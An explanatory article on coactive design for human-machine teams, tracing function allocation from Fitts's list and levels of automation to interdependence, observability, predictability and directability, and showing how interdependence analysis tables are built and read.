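# Coactive design and interdependence analysis: designing joint human-machine work without first dividing it

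## Function allocation, levels of automation and the case against dividing work

Coactive design is a method for designing systems in which people and machines carry out an activity together. The designer asks how each partner's work depends on the other's. For example, a robot's operator may need to see the robot's progress, and the robot may need information from the operator. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and Delft University of Technology introduced the method in 2010 and 2011. They contrasted it with function allocation, an older practice in which a designer decides which tasks should go to the person and which to the machine.

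### Fitts's list

Research on function allocation began in March 1951 with a plan for studying air traffic control. Ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University had spent the previous summer visiting facilities, interviewing controllers and working out what a human operator ought to be doing there. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) held that the decision to build any piece of equipment depends on one question, "What should men do and what should machines do?" It offered eleven statements as a general answer. The table below shortens the version reprinted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). Entries in the same row are not pairs.

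| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Long-term storage of information, with recall at the right time | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
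| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

A designer who takes the list literally automates everything in the right-hand column and leaves the rest to people. Later writers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The 1951 group was more careful than its followers, writing that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. They also recognized that cost, training and the upkeep of skills affect the choice. In 1962 Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Machines can now do much of what the left-hand column assigns to people. De Winter and Dodou, who defend the list, already granted in 2011 that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers.

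Practitioners kept using the list anyway. A 1997 review cited by de Winter and Dodou found that the list, or some variant of it, was the most widely used allocation technique, and its simplicity surely helped. But the list compares people and machines in general, while a designer has to know which will do better at a particular console. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 1985 assessment by Price, who found that allocation methods had a "general weakness of applicability" because they relied on large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to the conditions of a system not yet built.

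Designers have to identify functions before they can allocate them, and they usually do this with hierarchical task analysis. An analyst states the goal of the work, splits it into subtasks, and keeps splitting them until each piece is small enough to examine by itself. Coactive design keeps this step but changes what the designer does next.

### The ten levels

Fitts's list assigns each function to either a person or a machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and mechanical arms at a distance. Engineers at the time could not build a fully autonomous robot for this work, so Sheridan and Verplank described intermediate arrangements in which the computer takes over part of a decision. They paired these with supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to a machine and then monitors it.

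Most people know the scale in the condensed form that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made standard. It runs from level 1, where the human decides and does everything, to level 10, where the computer "decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human". At level 4 the computer "suggests one alternative", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the wording quoted here.

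Parasuraman and his co-authors also separated four types of function to which a designer can apply the scale: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A collision-warning system might gather and analyse radar data with no human help but leave the pilot to make the turn. Rating each function separately describes such a system more precisely than a single number for the whole machine.

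Intermediate levels of automation were also attractive as a way to keep the operator involved, as Endsley and Kaber (1999) describe in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Someone who only watches a machine tends to lose track of the situation, and then copes badly when the machine fails and they have to take over.

The condensed scale leaves out much of the 1978 original, which filled three pages. Sheridan and Verplank listed the human's and the computer's functions in separate columns and drew arrows between them to show both at work. They also limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step". Researchers later applied the ten levels to whole missions and teams, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

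### What a division of tasks leaves out

Critics of function allocation start from the fact that tasks still interact after a designer divides them. Johnson and colleagues show this with a version of level 6, in which the computer selects an action, informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", and reports what it did only if the human asks. This works only if the human watches while the computer proceeds and has some way to stop it, but the original table contains no stop function. Johnson and colleagues attribute the gap to treating the work as a sequence of separate steps when the human and computer are active at the same time.

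Suppose the designer lets the computer go straight from collecting options to choosing one, without waiting for a request. The machine becomes more autonomous, but the human no longer sees the options and loses the chance to steer the choice. Ranking the collection of options below the selection of one is also doubtful, because a party that can filter the options before anyone else sees them may hold most of the power.

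A single number also obscures an ambiguity in the word "autonomy", which can mean self-sufficiency (the machine can do the task without help) or self-directedness (it is free from outside control). A level-6 machine can perform every part of the task work, so it is fully autonomous in the first sense, but if it acts only when the human asks, it has no autonomy in the second.

A deeper objection is that automation changes the person's remaining work. In 1997, Sarter and colleagues gave the name "substitution myth" to the belief that a machine can take over a human activity without changing the rest of the system. Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods developed the criticism in 2002, and in the same year Sidney Dekker and Woods applied it directly to Fitts. Dekker and Woods argued that people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a designer can trade off, and that automation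 creates new ones, often in unexpected places. When an autopilot takes over the flying, for example, the pilot gains the new job of monitoring it, while the old skill fades. They advised developers to stop asking "who does what" and ask instead how to make automated systems into team players.

The argument is strong but somewhat unfair to Fitts. As de Winter and Dodou point out, the 1951 report includes the autopilot example and warns against assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when they break down. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also say in their abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". So the leading advocates of allocation never believed the myth in its crude form. The critics can fairly say that designers can't learn from either the list or the ten levels what the change will be. De Winter and Dodou fairly reply that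 designers can't get an explicit answer from theories of human-machine partnership on whether to automate a given function. Defenders of levels of automation have also replied to the critics.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, draw another objection from organization theory. They quote James March and Herbert Simon on the assignment problem, or how to match jobs to people: "if taken literally, problems of coordination are eliminated". The problem assumes that every activity is listed in advance, so once each has an owner there is nothing left to coordinate. But real activities have what March and Simon called a "contingent character", meaning that whether and when a step is necessary depends on how other steps turn out. If a search robot finds a door jammed, its operator's next job changes too, and the tasks assigned beforehand do not cover it.

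### Reassigning tasks during the work

An obvious fix is to let the division change as the work goes on. Whether the human or the machine is better at a task may change from one hour to the next, and researchers have built systems that shift tasks between them at run time. The idea has several names, including adjustable autonomy, sliding autonomy and dynamic task allocation. *Human automation interaction research* (2013) calls it "adaptive automation" and describes it as assigning functions in real time to manage workload and get the best performance.

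Johnson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on such systems for years, argue that the difficulty is identifying what to adjust and when. Each reassignment is a new function allocation made in the middle of the job. The system has to predict how the change will affect everything else the partners are doing, and neither a ranking of strengths nor a level number contains that information. For example, a robot might hand the steering back to its operator because its estimate of its own position has become poor, while the operator is studying another robot's camera feed. The transfer then gives the task to the party less ready for it and adds a sudden handover to the work of both.

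Some designers try to calculate when a system should act. In 2008 Wu and colleagues estimated a driver's workload from age, speed and the curvature of the road, and used the estimate to space out messages from in-vehicle systems. De Winter and Dodou doubt that such calculations hold outside the laboratory, where drivers face many influences that the model omits. Mixed-initiative interaction, a related approach, is more flexible because either the person or the machine can start contributing while the work is under way. Johnson and colleagues object that in practice it still centres on who holds which task and who has the authority to act.

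### Joint activity

Coactive design draws on the psychology of language to explain what work might involve beyond its assigned pieces. In *Using language*, Clark (1996) compares playing a Mozart sonata alone with playing a Mozart duet. A soloist decides when to begin, how fast to go and when to slow down, while duet partners have to make those decisions jointly. Clark then imagines playing his part of the duet twice on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once with his friend Michael. A listener who heard only Clark's part might notice no difference, even though Clark coordinated every action with Michael's in the second performance. He calls the solo performance an autonomous action and his part in the duet a participatory action, which a person performs only as part of a joint action.

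Allocating functions for the duet would take a few seconds, since one player gets the upper part and the other gets the lower. That allocation would be correct, but it would leave out nearly everything that makes duets hard.

Players manage the rest by relying on common ground, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Common ground lets people be brief. For example, a relay runner coming up behind a teammate can shout "stick", and the teammate reaches back for the baton.

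The relay example comes from *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a book chapter that extended Clark's ideas about conversation to teamwork in general. Klein and his colleagues studied relay races, road traffic and high-school football coaching. They count an activity as joint when the parties intend to work together and each party's work depends on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and combine the halves at the end are not engaged in joint activity, because they work in parallel. To coordinate, the parties must be able to predict and redirect one another, and they must share enough common ground.

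Joint activity depends on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to keep the coordination going. In their example, Bob wants to follow Alice home from a party because he does not know the way. Alice must therefore drive more slowly, avoid dodging through traffic, and skip the complicated short cut. If a third person arranged the convoy and Bob is unsure that Alice ever agreed, he may see her turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost, and leave, while Alice circles back to look for him. The coordination then fails even though both can drive and each has only one car to drive.

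This theory describes people, and applying it to machines is an analogy. It is far from clear that a robot can intend to work with someone or enter an unspoken agreement. Klein and colleagues themselves caution that a single model such as conversation can mislead, since it doesn't cover teams that follow a plan or take orders from a leader. The theory's practical demands depend less on whether its psychology applies to robots. An engineer can build a robot that signals before it abandons a task, whether or not it can have intentions.

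### The origin of coactive design

Matthew Johnson, a researcher at IHMC who was also a doctoral student at Delft, and his co-authors named the approach in a paper for a 2010 workshop on coordination, organizations, institutions and norms. In the May/June 2011 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, they proposed to a wider readership that design be organized around interdependence, roughly the ways partners rely on each other during joint activity.

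Their argument allowed for capable machines. They noted that developers of unmanned aircraft first had to get the aircraft to fly stably by itself, then had to decide how much to let it do without permission, and only later had to make several aircraft and their operators work as a team. A machine needs some independence first, because one that can do nothing alone has little to offer a partner.

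The 2011 article also contains an early interdependence analysis, which redraws the level-6 example as a table of what the human and the computer each do and what each depends on the other for. The analysis draws on the "Un-Fitts List", a 2002 answer to Fitts from Robert Hoffman and others at IHMC and elsewhere, which emphasized how people and machines can enhance each other's abilities and make up for each other's limits. The article claims that this sort of analysis has "a great deal of predictive power" and can show a designer what is critical, what is optional, and how a change in one party's abilities will affect the relationship. It supports the claim with reasoning and a hypothetical example but reports no experiment, so it was still to be shown that analysing interdependence describes joint work better than allocating functions does.

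## Interdependence and its three requirements: observability, predictability and directability

In 2014, Johnson and colleagues defined interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that the parties to a joint activity rely on to manage their dependencies. Some of those dependencies are necessary to the work, and others are only opportunities to do it better. Dictionaries equate interdependence with mutual dependence, and researchers who study organizations or software agents have often used the word without defining it. Johnson and colleagues' definition builds on the simpler notion of capacity.

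### Capacity and dependence

Capacity is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources a party needs to do an activity competently by itself. Johnson and colleagues use the example of a robot that fetches a can of soda. The robot needs the skills to plan a path to the refrigerator, avoid obstacles, open the door and pick up the can. It also has to know where it and the refrigerator are and how to identify the right can. Even then, it may fail for lack of resources if its battery is low or it moves too slowly to deliver the soda within 30 seconds.

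A party is dependent if it lacks a capacity that the activity requires in a given context, and independent if it lacks none. A change in context can make an independent party dependent, such as when a robot's battery runs down. This definition applies whether or not anyone is available to help, so a robot that can't open the refrigerator is dependent even if nobody else is in the house.

People also call someone dependent who has to wait for permission or keep pace with somebody else. A robot that must wait for its owner's approval to open the refrigerator still has the capacity to open it. Johnson and colleagues class such cases as interdependence because they concern how two parties regulate each other. This distinction between capacity and permission follows the two meanings of autonomy in the 2011 article, self-sufficiency and self-directedness respectively.

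### Relationships that manage dependencies

When a party lacks something, a designer can set up a relationship to make up for it. Suppose a warehouse robot can't read damaged labels. A worker could read them from the robot's camera image, or the robot could carry damaged boxes to the worker's desk. Both relationships exist because the robot can't read the labels, but they remedy this differently, and the designer's creative work is in devising the remedy.

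Older theories supplied parts of this idea. In 1959 the social psychologists Thibaut and Kelley described interdependence as a relationship in which each of two people has some power over the other. In a 1994 study of coordination across several disciplines, Malone and Crowston defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", which identifies the purpose of the relationships. But they treated "dependence" and "interdependence" as synonyms and looked for dependencies between activities. Johnson and colleagues also look at the parties, because one partner can often help another in ways that the task does not require.

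The best-known classification of interdependence is in James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967), which distinguishes three types by how one unit's output affects another. In pooled interdependence, units contribute to the same whole without dealing with each other, like the branches of a bank. In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input, as on an assembly line. In reciprocal interdependence, outputs go both ways. An airline's mechanics, for example, hand serviceable aircraft to its flight crews, who hand back aircraft that need service. Johnson and colleagues find these types relevant but too coarse for partners who work on the same step at the same time. Two people carrying a table downstairs, for instance, adjust every step to each other without handing over any finished output. Classifying this as reciprocal interdependence at very short intervals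 would not help a designer work out what the two need to see or say.

The relationships must also be complementary, meaning that what one side provides must fit what the other needs. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a locomotive pulling a cargo car. The car can't move without the engine, and the engine has nowhere to put the cargo without the car. The coupling between them must fit at both ends and bear the load. The engine and car depend on each other only while they share the job of moving cargo. Without that job, the engine could leave the car behind. Similarly, in a human-machine team, if an operator needs to know where a robot is, the robot must be able to report its position in a form the operator can read.

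A remedy can create new dependencies. A guide dog meets a blind person's need for help in finding the way, but the person then needs some means of controlling where the dog goes. That need exists only while the dog is guiding. Johnson and colleagues describe such effects as a cascade, in which a dependency leads to a relationship, the relationship leads to further dependencies, and so on. In the warehouse, having a worker read labels from the camera image creates a need for a working video link and for a worker who is watching it. The designer therefore has to check the whole system again after each choice, which is a practical way to act on the old warning about the substitution myth.

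### Hard and soft interdependence

The cargo car's need for an engine is a hard dependency, because the work can't happen without the engine. Soft interdependence is optional. Johnson and colleagues give the examples of progress reports ("I'm running late"), warnings ("Watch your step"), offers to pick up a colleague's prescription, and remarks on unexpected events, such as rain starting. The person receiving the help has the capacity to do the job alone, but does it faster or more safely with the help.

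Johnson and colleagues say that most robotics work deals with hard interdependence, and they suspect that skill in handling soft interdependence separates great teams from good ones. They offer this as an observation, without data. Soft interdependence is a useful category even if they are wrong, because a function allocation has no obvious place for soft help. If the robot can do a task alone, the designer gives it the task without asking whether help from the operator would make the robot more reliable.

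Whether a dependency is hard or soft depends on the standard of performance. If a robot takes two minutes to fetch a soda by itself, help is optional when its owner is willing to wait but necessary when the owner wants the soda in 30 seconds. A designer therefore has to decide what counts as competent work before classifying dependencies as hard or soft.

Partners need common ground, but they can't share everything they know. Johnson and colleagues propose that knowledge is relevant if some interdependence relationship relies on it. The worker who reads labels for the robot needs to know which box it is holding, but not the temperature of its motors.

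### Observability

Partners can't maintain such relationships unless they can understand and influence each other during the work. Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements from this need: observability, predictability and directability. They don't propose a numerical scale for any of them, so the measures suggested below are possible tests of each requirement, not part of their method.

Observability means that each party makes the relevant aspects of its status visible to others, along with what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. Each party must also be able to notice and interpret the other's signals. A robot might display its progress and how sure it is of its position, and it might need to detect whether its operator is looking at the screen or has left the room.

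In a field study that Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen published in 2007, a team of scientists worked without observability. They sent commands to a robot in a desert but could not watch it carry them out. The researchers concluded that watching the robot would have given the scientists enough context to sort out ambiguous problems.

An experimenter could measure observability by stopping the work at random moments, asking the operator what the robot is doing, and comparing the answers with the robot's log. Human-factors researchers already test situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, by freezing a simulation and questioning the operator. The experimenter would also check how often the robot correctly registers what the human is doing.

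### Predictability

A party is predictable if others can reasonably rely on its actions when they plan their own. Each party must also take the others' likely actions into account. A forklift driver can work near a delivery robot that always stops at marked crossings, and the robot must be able to roughly predict where the forklift is going. Johnson and colleagues allow for several ways of achieving this, such as agreeing on procedures in advance or giving each partner a model of the other. The model may be anything from a formal simulation to an on-screen symbol that operators learn in training.

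In the desert study, the scientists kept asking why the robot had made certain decisions. Johnson and colleagues count this as a failure of predictability. The example is awkward because the scientists were asking about something the robot had already done. A clearer failure would be a robot that turns toward an operator who was sure it would go straight.

Predictability is easy to measure in principle. The experimenter asks the human what the robot will do in the next ten seconds and scores the forecast against what happens, then scores the robot's forecasts of the human in the same way. A high score may only mean that the situation was simple, so the test has to include moments when the robot could plausibly do any of several things.

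### Directability

Directability is the ability to influence what another party does and to accept influence in return. It includes explicit commands, such as assigning a task or a role, and gentler influence, such as guidance, a suggestion or a well-timed warning. Coactive design therefore keeps function allocation as one of several ways for partners to direct each other.

Earlier writers mostly thought of directability as people directing machines. In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods and others listed it among ten challenges for making automation a team player, but they described only the machine as taking direction. Johnson and colleagues add that machines can also direct people, as when a robot asks for help at a doorway or warns its operator that an arm is about to hit a wall.

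The desert team had almost no such influence. The scientists had no authority over some of the robot's actions, so when it chose badly they could do nothing about it, even when they understood the mistake.

An engineer could measure directability as the share of interventions that change the robot's behaviour as intended, together with the delay before the change. Measuring the machine's influence on the human is harder because compliance is not always good. An operator who brakes at every false alarm is highly directable but works badly. A fair measure would count only the cases in which the operator was right to act on the warning.

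### The human as a full actor

Johnson and colleagues built the three requirements into their coactive system model, a diagram of the partners and what passes between them. They started from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis on collaborative control, in which a robot that is unsure about an obstacle can ask a human and decide for itself if no answer comes in time. Fong's advance was to model the robot's perception and cognition separately, so that a human could help with either. In his model, however, the human's only role is to help the robot.

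In the coactive model, the human also senses, reasons and acts, sometimes directly on the world rather than through the robot. The robot can therefore help the human as well as receive help. This help can be with any process, including sensing and acting, whereas Fong had considered only perception and cognition. For example, a friend who mentions seeing the book you want in a local shop has done some sensing for you, and a friend who holds a door open has done some acting. The model sets no order of operations, so a new observation may change a plan, a decision or the interpretation of earlier data.

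Johnson and colleagues treat the three requirements as the interface between the partners. They use "interface" to mean the boundary between two systems, of which a screen is only one example. This interface separates the teamwork from each partner's own task work, so an engineer can describe the robot as a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and the human in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, without reconciling the two theories.

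Although the designer asks the same questions about the human and the robot in this model, the answers must differ, because an engineer can rewrite the robot's software but can only train, instruct or instrument the human. The human usually has more authority too, since people answer for the results when something goes wrong.

### Aiming for enough

An operator who receives every reading from every sensor may miss the one that matters. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and they tell designers to provide only enough observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships they have chosen. Designers can then ask specifically what information to share, who has to share it with whom, and when it is relevant, rather than aiming for openness in general.

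SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a report from a European Union aviation project, cites several experiments in which more transparent systems improved people's performance while workload fell or stayed the same. These results are still compatible with the warning about too much information, because the experiments may not have given people enough to burden them. They suggest that designers today are more likely to give operators too little information than too much.

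SafeTeam also raises a harder problem for sufficiency. When a new machine frees some of an operator's time, the employer tends to fill it with other duties, an effect safety researchers call the law of stretched systems. A display that was sufficient for an operator running one robot may no longer be sufficient a year later, when she is running three. The designer can only establish that a system is sufficient for the work as it was when it was analyzed.

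### Interdependence first, automation second

In *The fundamental principle of coactive design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that designers should first work out what the partners will need from each other, then use the answer to decide how to build the machine's own abilities. The paper's subtitle states this principle as "Interdependence must shape autonomy". Engineers usually build the automation first and then design an interface for it, so the automation determines how people can interact with it.

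Suppose a route planner computes a single best route and discards everything else. No interface can then show the driver the alternatives, or let her exclude a bridge that she knows is closed, because the planner kept no alternatives and accepts no constraints. To make it observable and directable, the programmer has to write a different planner. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, a short restatement of the theory, makes the general point that the three requirements shape the robot's autonomous capabilities as well as the user interface.

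Coactive design researchers expect observability, predictability and directability to become more necessary as machines improve. IHMC (2017) stated in a slide presentation that greater individual competence calls for more sophisticated collaborative skills. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) applied the idea to artificial intelligence, arguing that the needs of teamwork should guide which capabilities researchers build. This reasoning is plausible for complex work, since a machine that does more on its own gives its partners more to keep track of, and the group has run experiments on that kind of opacity. It is less plausible for routine work. A modern elevator is far more capable than one from 1900, which needed an attendant, but it requires much less of its riders.

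### Whether three requirements are enough

The three requirements closely resemble those of Klein and colleagues, who had earlier named common ground, mutual predictability and directability as the conditions for coordinating joint activity. Johnson and colleagues keep the last two and replace common ground with observability. The change makes sense for engineers because they can build observability, whereas common ground is a state that partners reach. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* points out that people learn over a lifetime how to establish common ground, but a robot has only the mechanisms that its designers give it.

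The IHMC researchers treat trust and explainability similarly, as products of the three requirements rather than additions to them. This is nearly right for trust, because an operator who can see what a robot is doing, predict what it will do and correct it has good grounds for deciding how far to rely on it. But a robot could meet all three requirements and still drop every third box, so well-founded trust also depends on the robot's capacity to do the task.

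Explainability fits less neatly into the three requirements. A designer can treat a machine's reasons as part of its status, and so include them under observability, but people can predict a machine without knowing its reasons. Most passengers can predict what an elevator will do but couldn't explain its control logic. The desert scientists wanted to know why the robot had done something, which a better forecast of its next move would not have told them. If operators have to investigate failures or answer for decisions, the designer should list explanations separately so that nobody forgets them.

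Predictability here includes legibility, which some roboticists treat as a separate property. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa argued in 2013 that motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer work out the goal. The two can conflict when, for example, a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups that stand side by side. The direct path is predictable, but for most of the way it could lead to either cup. An exaggerated curve to the left reveals the goal early but would look odd to someone who already knew it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the distinction but use one word for both "for simplicity". A designer who writes down only "predictable" may therefore choose the direct path when the human needs the curve to work out the goal.

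Observability and predictability overlap considerably with situation awareness and transparency. SafeTeam summarizes Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which are perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding them and projecting what comes next. It also describes a transparency model by Chen and colleagues with matching levels, in which the machine shows the operator what it is doing, why, and what to expect. Observability covers most of the first two levels and predictability covers the third. However, situation awareness is a state of the operator's mind, and a tired operator may lack it even when the robot is perfectly observable. Chen's model covers only information passed from machine to human, and neither framework has a counterpart to directability. The three requirements therefore add the power to intervene and the demand that each requirement hold in both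 directions.

The three requirements also don't cover a partner's willingness to cooperate, because the theory assumes a joint activity from the start. Johnson and colleagues say that they do not directly address one of the ten challenges from 2004, controlling the costs of joint activity. Every report, forecast and correction takes somebody's attention, and the three requirements do not account for this.

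### Rating how cooperative a partner seems

In 2011, Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson had already listed eight characteristics of a good agent for joint activity: observability, monitorability (others can appraise its progress), communicativeness, self-assessment, reliability, directability, selectivity about what deserves attention, and coordination. Monitorability and communicativeness are largely ways of being observable, and reliability includes being predictable. Self-assessment adds something to the three requirements, because a robot must be able to detect its own limits before it can show them to anyone.

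In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) turned the eight characteristics into a questionnaire, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale. People rate statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent could communicate its status to me" from 1 to 6. A companion questionnaire, the Teaming Perception Scale, has nine statements about the team as a whole, the respondent's contribution and the partner's.

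In the first of three studies, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on limited hints. Each student played two games with another person, two with a program whose rules came from human play, and two with a program that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The average cooperativity ratings were 4.1 for the human partner, 3.7 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the learned one. Attig and colleagues had expected this order, because people find the learned program's style of play harder to interpret. After the games but before the ratings, they told the students whether each partner had been human, which may explain some of the small difference between the human and the rule-based program, but not the large gap between the two programs.

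In the second study, 182 people checked encyclopedia articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot, which differed in how much they served the user's goal. In the third, 133 electric car drivers rated a Tesla trip planner. They answered only the cooperativity questions, because a route planner has too little agency for anyone to feel part of a team with it.

Answers to the cooperativity scale were highly consistent, with an average reliability of 0.93 out of 1. Attig and colleagues dropped one of the original 15 statements, about whether the partner could tell that the two had different approaches, because it fitted poorly with the rest. The teaming scale did less well. Its questions about the respondent's own contribution had an average reliability of only 0.55, and the Hanabi players rated themselves about equally cooperative whoever their partner was.

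For designers, the most important result is that the cooperativity statements all appeared to measure a single quality. Attig and colleagues suggest that low scores on particular statements can show which ability a system lacks. But if ratings of observability and directability rise and fall together, a low score on one may only reflect a general dislike of the partner. The scale also correlated strongly with perceived competence (0.74) and with a measure of how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems (0.68). Nobody has yet linked the scores to task performance or error rates. The questionnaire measures how cooperative a partner seems, so a designer who wants to know whether an operator can predict a robot still has to test the operator's predictions.

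### From requirements to specifications

MITRE, a non-profit organization that does engineering research for the US government, published a long set of requirements for engineers who write specifications for contractors. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) sorts the research literature into ten themes, including observability, predictability and directability, and lists requirements for each in the form "the automation shall". SafeTeam drew directly on coactive design to write seven principles for people with little training in human factors.

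| Requirement | Examples from McDermott and colleagues | Counterpart in SafeTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Notify the human when the level of automation changes; show intermediate results in a form people can follow | Agents share their status and intentions, and interpret those of others |
| Predictability | Communicate which actions it can and cannot accomplish toward a goal; predict what human teammates will do | No principle of its own; partly covered by sharing intentions and by reliability |
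| Directability | Let the operator redirect its resources, stop it or take manual control | The operator can guide, control and influence the system |

Adaptations of the three requirements partly lose their two-way character. McDermott and colleagues use observability for what the human sees of the machine. They put the machine's ability to read human signals under a separate theme, common ground, and warnings to the operator under another, directing attention. They use directability to mean that people direct machines, because in their view humans are ultimately accountable. SafeTeam likewise writes its directability principle only for the human operator. Both choices suit safety-critical work, but a designer who reads only the headings could miss that Johnson and colleagues meant the requirements to apply in both directions.

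Some of the MITRE requirements also cannot be verified as written. One requires the automation to behave predictably "under all circumstances", which no test could cover. McDermott and colleagues expect engineers to tailor the list. They recommend interviews of about 90 minutes with at least three to five experienced people in each role to find out which requirements matter for a given system. Like the idea of sufficiency, the interviews replace a general demand for openness with what a particular pilot or mission manager needs to know.

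SafeTeam applied its principles to a digital assistant that predicts unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway outside safe limits for speed or flight path. The team split the landing into tasks, assigned the prediction to the assistant, and listed every other task the prediction would affect, including monitoring the aircraft's speed and track, announcing the plan to the other pilot, and calling out deviations. The pilots keep these tasks, but each one changes once the assistant has given its forecast.

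## How an interdependence analysis table is built and read

A designer can't specify what partners must observe, predict or direct until she knows where each could need or use the other's help. Johnson and colleagues devised the interdependence analysis table to find those places. The table lists the pieces of the work down the side and the team members across the top. The designer colours each cell to show how well one member could do a piece of work, or how that member could help someone else do it.

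The coactive design method begins with the identification process, in which the designer fills in and reads the table to produce a list of relationships and their requirements. Next, in selection and implementation, she chooses mechanisms, such as a display or an alarm, that meet the requirements. In the evaluation of change, she examines how each mechanism affects the rest of the system, and she often has to go back to the table.

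### Setting up the rows and columns

The designer starts with a task analysis, knowledge of the team members' abilities, and a description of their working conditions. The leftmost columns hold an ordinary hierarchical task analysis. The next column lists the capacities each subtask requires. Johnson and colleagues include anything a partner might supply, such as sensing, recognizing, deciding or acting, which is broader than the knowledge and reasoning that some earlier methods also recorded. A subtask that needs several capacities takes up several rows.

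Splitting a task into smaller rows can show more precisely where the robot needs help. If "fetch a mug" is a single row, the designer can record only that the robot does it poorly. If she splits it into finding a route, recognizing the mug, gripping it and opening the kitchen door, she may find that the robot is weak at recognizing mugs and can't open doors at all. A person could help with either problem, but in different ways. Johnson and colleagues say only that the analyst should reach an appropriate level of detail. A sensible rule is to keep splitting a row as long as its parts would get different colours.

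The remaining columns show the team alternatives. Each alternative has one column for the performer, who mainly does the work, and one for each supporter. A column can stand for a named individual, a role or a category of people. A team of one human and one robot has two alternatives, because either can perform while the other supports. The designer fills in both, even for work she expects to give to the robot, because the robot might also be able to help a human do it.

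The table grows quickly with the size of the team. If each of *n* members takes a turn as performer, there are *n* alternatives with *n* columns each, so two partners need four columns and five need 25. Giving each role a column, rather than each member, reduces the number. For example, six identical drones can share a column unless they need to help one another.

### Two colour codes

The same four colours have different meanings for performers and supporters. The examples below come from Johnson and colleagues.

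| Colour | Performer's capacity | Supporter's possible help |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it: a robot finds its way around an office unaided | Raises efficiency: a robot works out the shortest route much faster than a human |
| Yellow | Not fully reliable: a robot sometimes fails to recognize a coffee mug | Raises reliability: a human helps the robot recognize mugs |
| Orange | Some capacity, but not enough: a robot can lift 50 pounds and the load is heavier | Required: someone must take part of the weight |
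| Red | None: a robot has no means of opening a door | None possible: the performer has to work alone |

The performer's colours run from most to least able, but the supporter's do not. A supporter with an orange cell may be just as able as one with a green cell, because orange means the performer can't do without the help and green means the help only saves time. Required help includes authorization, so if a robot can cross a road but must wait for its operator's permission, the operator's cell is orange.

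A supporter's colour therefore depends partly on the performer. Suppose engineers give the 50-pound robot a stronger arm. If help from the human who used to share the load now only speeds up the lift, her cell changes from orange to green, even though her own abilities are the same.

### Reading the pairs

The designer next reads each performer's cell together with the supporter's cell beside it. Johnson and colleagues advise looking for three patterns: one member lacks a capacity that another can provide, one member is unreliable and another can make up for it, or members' abilities overlap, so they may be able to help each other even when neither needs it. Applying the two colour codes to the most informative pairs gives the following readings.

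| Performer | Supporter | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | The performer works alone, and there is no relationship to support |
| Green | Green | Optional help would make the work faster |
| Green | Orange | The performer is able but needs permission |
| Yellow | Yellow | Optional help would prevent some failures |
| Yellow | Red | Nobody can catch the performer's failures, so engineers must improve the performer |
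| Orange | Orange | The work needs both parties |
| Red | Orange | The supporter must supply the whole capacity |
| Orange or red | Red | This alternative can't work |

Orange supporter cells mark hard interdependence, and yellow and green ones mark soft interdependence. The table separates green-green pairs, where help would save time, from green-red ones, so the designer can decide whether the time saved justifies the work of building that help. She doesn't have to support every relationship she finds. She can also connect cells in successive rows to trace the different ways a team could complete the whole job.

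### A robot that asks about an obstacle

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that asks a remote human for help, an example borrowed from Fong's *Collaborative Control* (2001), the thesis behind their system model. Fong (2002) argued that robots should be "active partners" that can start an exchange themselves instead of waiting for commands. His robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable, so it might stop in front of tall grass that it could safely drive through.

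| Capacity needed to avoid an obstacle | Robot as performer | Remote human as supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | Green | Red |
| Interpret whether it is passable | Yellow | Yellow |
| Drive through it or around it | Green | Red |

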